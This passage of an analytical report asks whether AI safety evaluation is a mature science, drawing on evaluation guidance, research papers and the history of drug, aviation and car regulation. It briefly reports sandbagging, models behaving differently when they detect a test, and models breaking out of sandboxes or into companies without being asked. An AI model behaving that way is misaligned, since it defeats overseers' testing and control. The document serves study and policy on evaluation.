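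CAISI has also drafted voluntary, more general guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft in January 2026. The Princeton researchers praised the draft's structure but wanted it to treat reliability as a separate goal, with each task run several times and its wording deliberately varied. In its July guide, which builds on the draft, the international network tells evaluators to run several trials, report uncertainty and keep full records.

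Neither document covers everything a release decision depends on. CAISI's draft deals with automated benchmarks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves red teaming, propensity tests and human uplift studies for possible later guides. The Network also does not say which steps a small evaluator with little money should prioritize.

These methods are available, but there is less evidence that evaluators use them. Bean and colleagues' figure of 16.0% is the best count of statistical practice, but it covers papers published up to 2024, before the new guidance. In 2026 NIST still described mixed models as "not commonly employed among AI evaluators". METR does publish confidence intervals, so readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol results could see how little they could rely on the 71-hour estimate.

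## Is safety evaluation a mature science?

Safety evaluation is not yet a mature science by either of two published standards. Apollo Research proposed the first in January 2024, when it asked how far anyone could trust the result of an AI evaluation. A group from universities and AI companies proposed the second in March 2025 and also asked whether the field had institutions that could produce good results.

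### Two standards for a young field

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) describes three stages that most scientific and engineering fields go through, with aviation as the example:

1. **Nascent.** Researchers define basic terms and try out procedures, with few agreed practices. In the early 20th century, aviation pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably at all.
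2. **Maturing.** Researchers, companies and officials informally agree on good practice, but not firmly enough to support comprehensive laws. Apollo places aviation here from about 1920 to 1950.
3. **Mature.** The field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what should follow from a given result. Aviation reached this stage after about 1960.

Apollo called the evaluations of the time "much more an art than a science". It gave the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which in 2023 beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, using a new prompting method. When both models instead gave 32 answers to each question and submitted the most common one, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft published another prompting method and narrowly took the record. If the prompting method can change which of two models scores higher, it may also change whether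 a model is found to have crossed a safety threshold.

In a mature field, according to Apollo, evaluators could answer six questions about a test:

- What exactly does it measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Does the result hold under other conditions?
- Does the test give the same result when someone repeats it?
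- Can it support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses?
- How accurately do results from today's models predict what future models will do?

Apollo wanted this much rigour partly because blocking a release can cost a company a lot of money. The company may go to court, where a regulator would have to defend the test.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a science as a field whose theories can be turned into testable hypotheses. Its instruments give consistent results that also hold outside the experiment, and scientists keep improving them. The paper also draws three lessons from the history of other safety fields: evaluators should measure what matters in real use, they should keep refining their measures, and the institutions that can do this work need funding.

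Applying the first lesson to misinformation takes three kinds of work. A tester can check a model's statements for accuracy by reading them. Finding out whether people believe the false statements requires a study with people, and finding out how far those statements spread requires a study of the websites and social networks that carry them. Even a carefully built benchmark of factual accuracy covers only the first part.

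To illustrate the second lesson, suppose monitoring after release shows that a model writes working code but that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. The developer can then add a readability test to the ones it runs before the next release.

### The habits of a discipline

Besides good methods, a discipline needs agreed standards, replication, training, journals, and funding that doesn't come from the people its members are judging.

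Standards have advanced the most. CAISI and the international network of government bodies both produced voluntary guidance in 2026. Voluntary documents can still change what people do. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues credit the model card, which has a space for a model's results on different groups of people, with making it more common to measure performance separately for each group.

Replication is harder than it was in 2018. Raji and Buolamwini could repeat the *Gender Shades* audit because the companies sold their products to anyone. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests in a system card because they don't have the unreleased version of the model, the test questions or both. Keeping the questions secret does guard against training to the test. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's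 developers use one set of tests to improve a model during training. Before a release decision, the company runs another set, with prompts that the development team has never had access to, but this is still one part of the company checking another.

There is little public evidence on how evaluators learn their work. OpenAI chose its GPT-4 testers for their knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and law. AI evaluators don't need a licence, whereas the US government issued its first licences for pilots and mechanics in 1927, the same year it first certified an aircraft design.

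Academic benchmarks go through peer review, but Bean and colleagues found that only about half of those accepted by leading conferences came with evidence that they measured the right thing. The results used to decide releases mostly appear in system cards, which companies publish themselves. Journals have started to publish work on safety testing. In February 2026 *Science* published an article by Mougan and colleagues on how much testing regulators should require. One author declared a stake in Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment from which Claude models broke into real companies. A company that sells tests has an interest in how much testing regulators require, and the disclosure lets readers take that into account.

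Evaluation has also become expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that running HELM once, on 30 models in 2022, required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. The fees were that high even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use their models for free. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. Apollo asked governments and large developers to pay for research on evaluation methods, but funding from developers again raises the problem of independence.

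### Drugs, aircraft and cars

American drug law took more than half a century to reach its modern form. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, Congress passed the first Food and Drugs Act in 1906, after shocking reports about meat-packing plants, poisonous preservatives and worthless or dangerous medicines. The Act banned mislabelled and adulterated products from interstate trade. It didn't require companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it didn't prohibit false claims about cures.

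The FDA asked for a new law in 1933, but the bill was still pending in 1937, when Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people, many of them children. The 1938 Act required companies to show that new drugs were safe before marketing them. According to an FDA history, an application was approved automatically if the agency didn't act in time. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would treat a missed deadline in much the same way.

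The next change came after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. The United States largely avoided the disaster, partly because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, helped keep the drug off the American market. News of her role built support for a 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Four years later, the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone.

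Weidinger, Raji and colleagues get part of this history wrong. They date the FDA's creation to the 1938 Act, and they cite Harvey Wiley's experiments on volunteers known as the Poison Squad to show what a central agency can do. The FDA's own chronology dates the regulatory agency to 1927 and its present name to 1930. Wiley was at the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry when Congress funded his studies in 1902, and he left government in 1912, before the regulatory agency was founded. His public research still mattered, because it helped build support for the 1906 law. But the requirement to show that a drug was safe came in 1938, 36 years after the research began.

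In aviation, the industry itself asked for rules. Fatal accidents were routine in the early years, and industry leaders thought air travel couldn't reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, according to a history by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. At their urging, Congress passed a law in 1926 under which the Commerce Department certified aircraft and licensed pilots. The first certificate for an aircraft design went to a three-seat biplane on 29 March 1927, according to another FAA page.

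*First Type Certificate* describes how government engineers examined a plane's drawings and technical data. An inspector then visited the factory to check that the manufacturer was following the approved design. Finally, a company pilot and a federal inspector each flew one of the planes. A manufacturer that didn't want a certificate for the whole design had to put every plane through the same checks. Most AI evaluation resembles only the test flight. The closest equivalents of the factory visit are embedded evaluators and the training-run assessments that Apollo has proposed.

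Crashes still led to further changes. One killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931, another killed a senator in 1935, and in 1938 Congress created a board to investigate accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Certifying each plane separately had done little to prevent collisions, and in 1958 Congress created the agency that became the FAA. AI evaluators may have a similar gap, because a test of one copy of a model may not show what many copies will do when they can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

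The United States never required government approval for cars. Road deaths rose as cars became common, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966 after a campaign by Ralph Nader and others. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968, according to NHTSA, the road safety agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that the agency can order a recall when a product violates its standards. The report also says new designs, greater automation and federal standards have contributed to an 80% fall in the fatality rate over six decades.

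Self-certification can therefore work, but American car makers certify their vehicles against government standards, including standards for how well brakes must work. Under California's SB 53, each AI developer instead writes the framework it has to follow.

Checks after sale continued in all three industries. In 1993, the FDA combined several of its systems for reporting side effects into one, called MedWatch. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe how a US database of vaccine reactions helped reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. Health officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for boys aged 12 to 17.

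This history also weakens the argument for delaying AI rules until the science is mature. On Apollo's timetable, aviation wasn't "ready for law" until about 1960, but the government had been certifying aircraft since 1927. Drug companies had to prove that their drugs were safe 24 years before they had to prove that the drugs worked. Governments regulated both industries before the science was mature, although their first rules required less than the later ones.

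The comparison with product safety has limits. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argued that many proposed policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. METR has pointed out that an unreleased model can already be dangerous, unlike an unsold car. Unlike a drug, a model may also have no specific intended use and may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

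### Is the field maturing normally?

The work of UK AISI and CAISI fits the optimistic view that evaluation is simply young. UK AISI said the science was too new to certify a system as safe but kept testing models, while CAISI has been drafting the kind of guidance a maturing field needs. Developers began attacking language models on a large scale only in 2022. Within about four years, governments had set up testing institutes, run joint tests and published a shared guide. Aviation took more than 30 years to get from its first certificates to the stage Apollo calls mature. It would be unreasonable to expect a field this new to meet the standard physicists sometimes use, which requires a result to be five standard deviations from what chance would produce.

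However, AI changes faster than the tests do. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues note that benchmarks are useful for only a limited time, partly because the questions can end up in training data. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial of beginners in a laboratory, developers had released newer models than those used in the trial. An aircraft inspector in 1930, by contrast, could expect the next year's planes to work much like the current ones.

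Governments already rely on the results. EU law has required tests of the most capable models since August 2025. It also requires official measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable for their purpose, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive for the benefit. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, say regulators lack clear scientific methods for deciding when a required test meets this standard. They propose that a suitable test be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in a model, specific to the risk, and rigorous. But researchers still need to work out how much information is enough, how to tell whether two tests are equally effective, and how to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without losing information.

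Mougan and colleagues tested their approach on three hacking benchmarks. The cheapest gave a rough answer, the most expensive gave the most reliable one, and the third fell in between. Each was the least burdensome way to get its level of information, so the legal requirement of necessity didn't rule any of them out. Officials would still have to judge how much certainty was worth the cost. So the field may be maturing at a normal pace but still too slowly for the decisions that depend on it.

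### Is the field measuring the right things?

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues think safety evaluation has more fundamental problems than being new. Benchmarks gave AI researchers common goals, but they are poorly suited to the product decisions that developers and officials now use them to make. Many of the concepts they are supposed to measure, such as "general intelligence", are vague, and running more tests doesn't clarify them. The researchers cite a finding that by December 2023 less than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

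They also explain why AI is unusually hard to measure. People can use the same model for almost anything, its answers vary, and a user's relationship with a chatbot can develop in unexpected ways. The group includes Hanna Wallach of Microsoft and people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

Later evidence supports them, including the disagreement that Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks of bias, and OpenAI's failure to test GPT-4o for sycophancy.

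A defender of current practice could reply that useful measurement often comes before good theory. They could borrow an example from Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, in which disagreements between early thermometers led people to build better ones and eventually to understand temperature better. Tests of deception that disagree might likewise help researchers work out what they mean by deception. Developers' tests have also moved closer to real use since 2023. Google DeepMind learned from earlier releases that people would ask its models about medicine, jobs and current affairs, so it paid particular attention to those subjects. OpenAI has turned failures during internal use into new tests.

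But thermometer makers could check their instruments against something stable, such as the freezing point of water, while AI evaluators have no equivalent for harmlessness. Their closest reference is what happens when people use the model, which is why the lack of published comparisons between test results and real use matters so much.

### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that even much better tests couldn't provide the assurance people want. A model may fail a test because testers didn't draw out its full ability, and they have no principled way of telling when they have reached its limit.

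On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original 5% score was far below what the model could do.

Forecasting is harder still. Developers' safety frameworks often assume that a weaker warning sign will appear before a dangerous ability, leaving time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of this. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears between two scheduled tests, or a single advance may produce both at once.

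A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers could try to train it to show its full ability, but this requires examples of the task done well, and nobody can write examples of a type of attack that no person has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart still want testing to continue. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposed that regulators make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that development stop if a developer can't. They also want companies to set their limits well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. They admit they have no adequate answer to what should replace evaluation as the main way of keeping AI safe.

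No experiment can prove that a danger is absent, though, and regulators in other fields manage without such proof. A drug trial can miss a rare side effect, which doctors report later. A test may still support a more limited claim. Mougan and colleagues think a convincing failure on a simplified task is good evidence that a model won't succeed at the real one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse if testers were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can have versions without safeguards and can train the model further, but someone who steals the model could do the same. A safety claim that relies on the testers' advantage therefore also depends on the company's computer security.

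This reply is much weaker for a model that hides its abilities. Being better than human attackers doesn't help testers if the model can use abilities the testers haven't found.

The seriousness of the objection also depends on whether officials have to prove danger or developers have to prove safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites researchers on both sides. Righetti thinks a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. He wants tests whose results would convince officials to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. A test that demonstrates an ability gives officials the evidence they need to prove danger, but developers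 who have to prove safety need to know the most a model could do, which Barnett and Thiergart say no current test can establish.

### Does safety belong to the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question what evaluators choose to test. They argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that people can rarely judge the risk of misuse by looking at a model alone. A phishing email, for example, is usually an ordinary message with a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

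Narayanan and Kapoor think biology has the same problem, because most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are also ordinary questions in bioengineering. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, at the places where attacks happen. For example, email scanners catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They think red teams should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether someone could misuse a model, because the answer to that is always yes.

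They make exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of its use, such as images of child sexual abuse, and apply the argument less strongly to bias and accidents. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with many of their points but replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it.

The evidence from 2026 supports Cullen's middle position. The setting matters a lot, as OpenAI found when it tested the model behind the Hugging Face break-in with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But models differ too. Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out of Anthropic's sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, even if suspicion of a test explains part of the gap. The essay is also mainly about misuse by people, not about agents that break into a company without being asked.

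Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that developers would avoid looking hard for dangers they couldn't fix, because they would then have to admit to releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic did look hard at Mythos Preview's hacking ability and announced what it found. But it responded by limiting access, which is a defence outside the model.

### How the field scores

The table combines published standards with the usual practices of a discipline. The assessments in the last column are judgements, and people with different views of the field would change some of them.

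| Mark of a mature field | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what a test measures | Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity for 53.4% of benchmarks | Weak |
| Theories that people can test | Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks of the same subject rank models alike. Those of general ability did, but those of bias often didn't | Early |
| Wide coverage | OpenAI's tests didn't reveal how its long-running model would behave | Weak |
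| Results that hold in other conditions | Encarnación and colleagues found that web search cut a model's accuracy by up to eight points | Weak |
| Repeatable results | NIST has published better statistical methods, but says few evaluators use them | Partial |
| Statistical guarantees | METR publishes confidence intervals, but its main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 5 to 40 hours | Weak |
| Accurate forecasts | Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold partly because of progress it expects from future models, which nobody can check yet | Unproven |
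| Contact with real use | OpenAI built tests from failures in internal use, but gave no figures on how well they predict behaviour | Partial |
| Refinement over time | OpenAI added tests for sycophancy in 2025, and in 2026 it rejected a flawed coding benchmark | Good |
| Institutions and standards | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and government bodies in ten jurisdictions agreed a guide. Following it is voluntary | Partial |
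| Replication | OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a summary | Weak |
| Training and journals | *Science* published an article on how much testing to require, but evaluators need no licence | Early |
| Independent funding | METR took no fee from OpenAI, while Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work | Mixed |

These results put the field early in the maturing stage on Apollo's scale. By late 2026 it had government testers and written guidance, but a regulator still couldn't rely on most of its numbers in court.

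Some parts of the field are more mature than others. Hacking tests have an advantage because it is easy to tell whether a model has taken control of a network. In 2024, Apollo thought fairness research was ahead because it already had audits, model cards and agreed procedures, but benchmarks of bias still often give conflicting results. Tests for scheming are the least developed. Researchers can't compare their results with cases from ordinary use because nobody has confirmed one yet.
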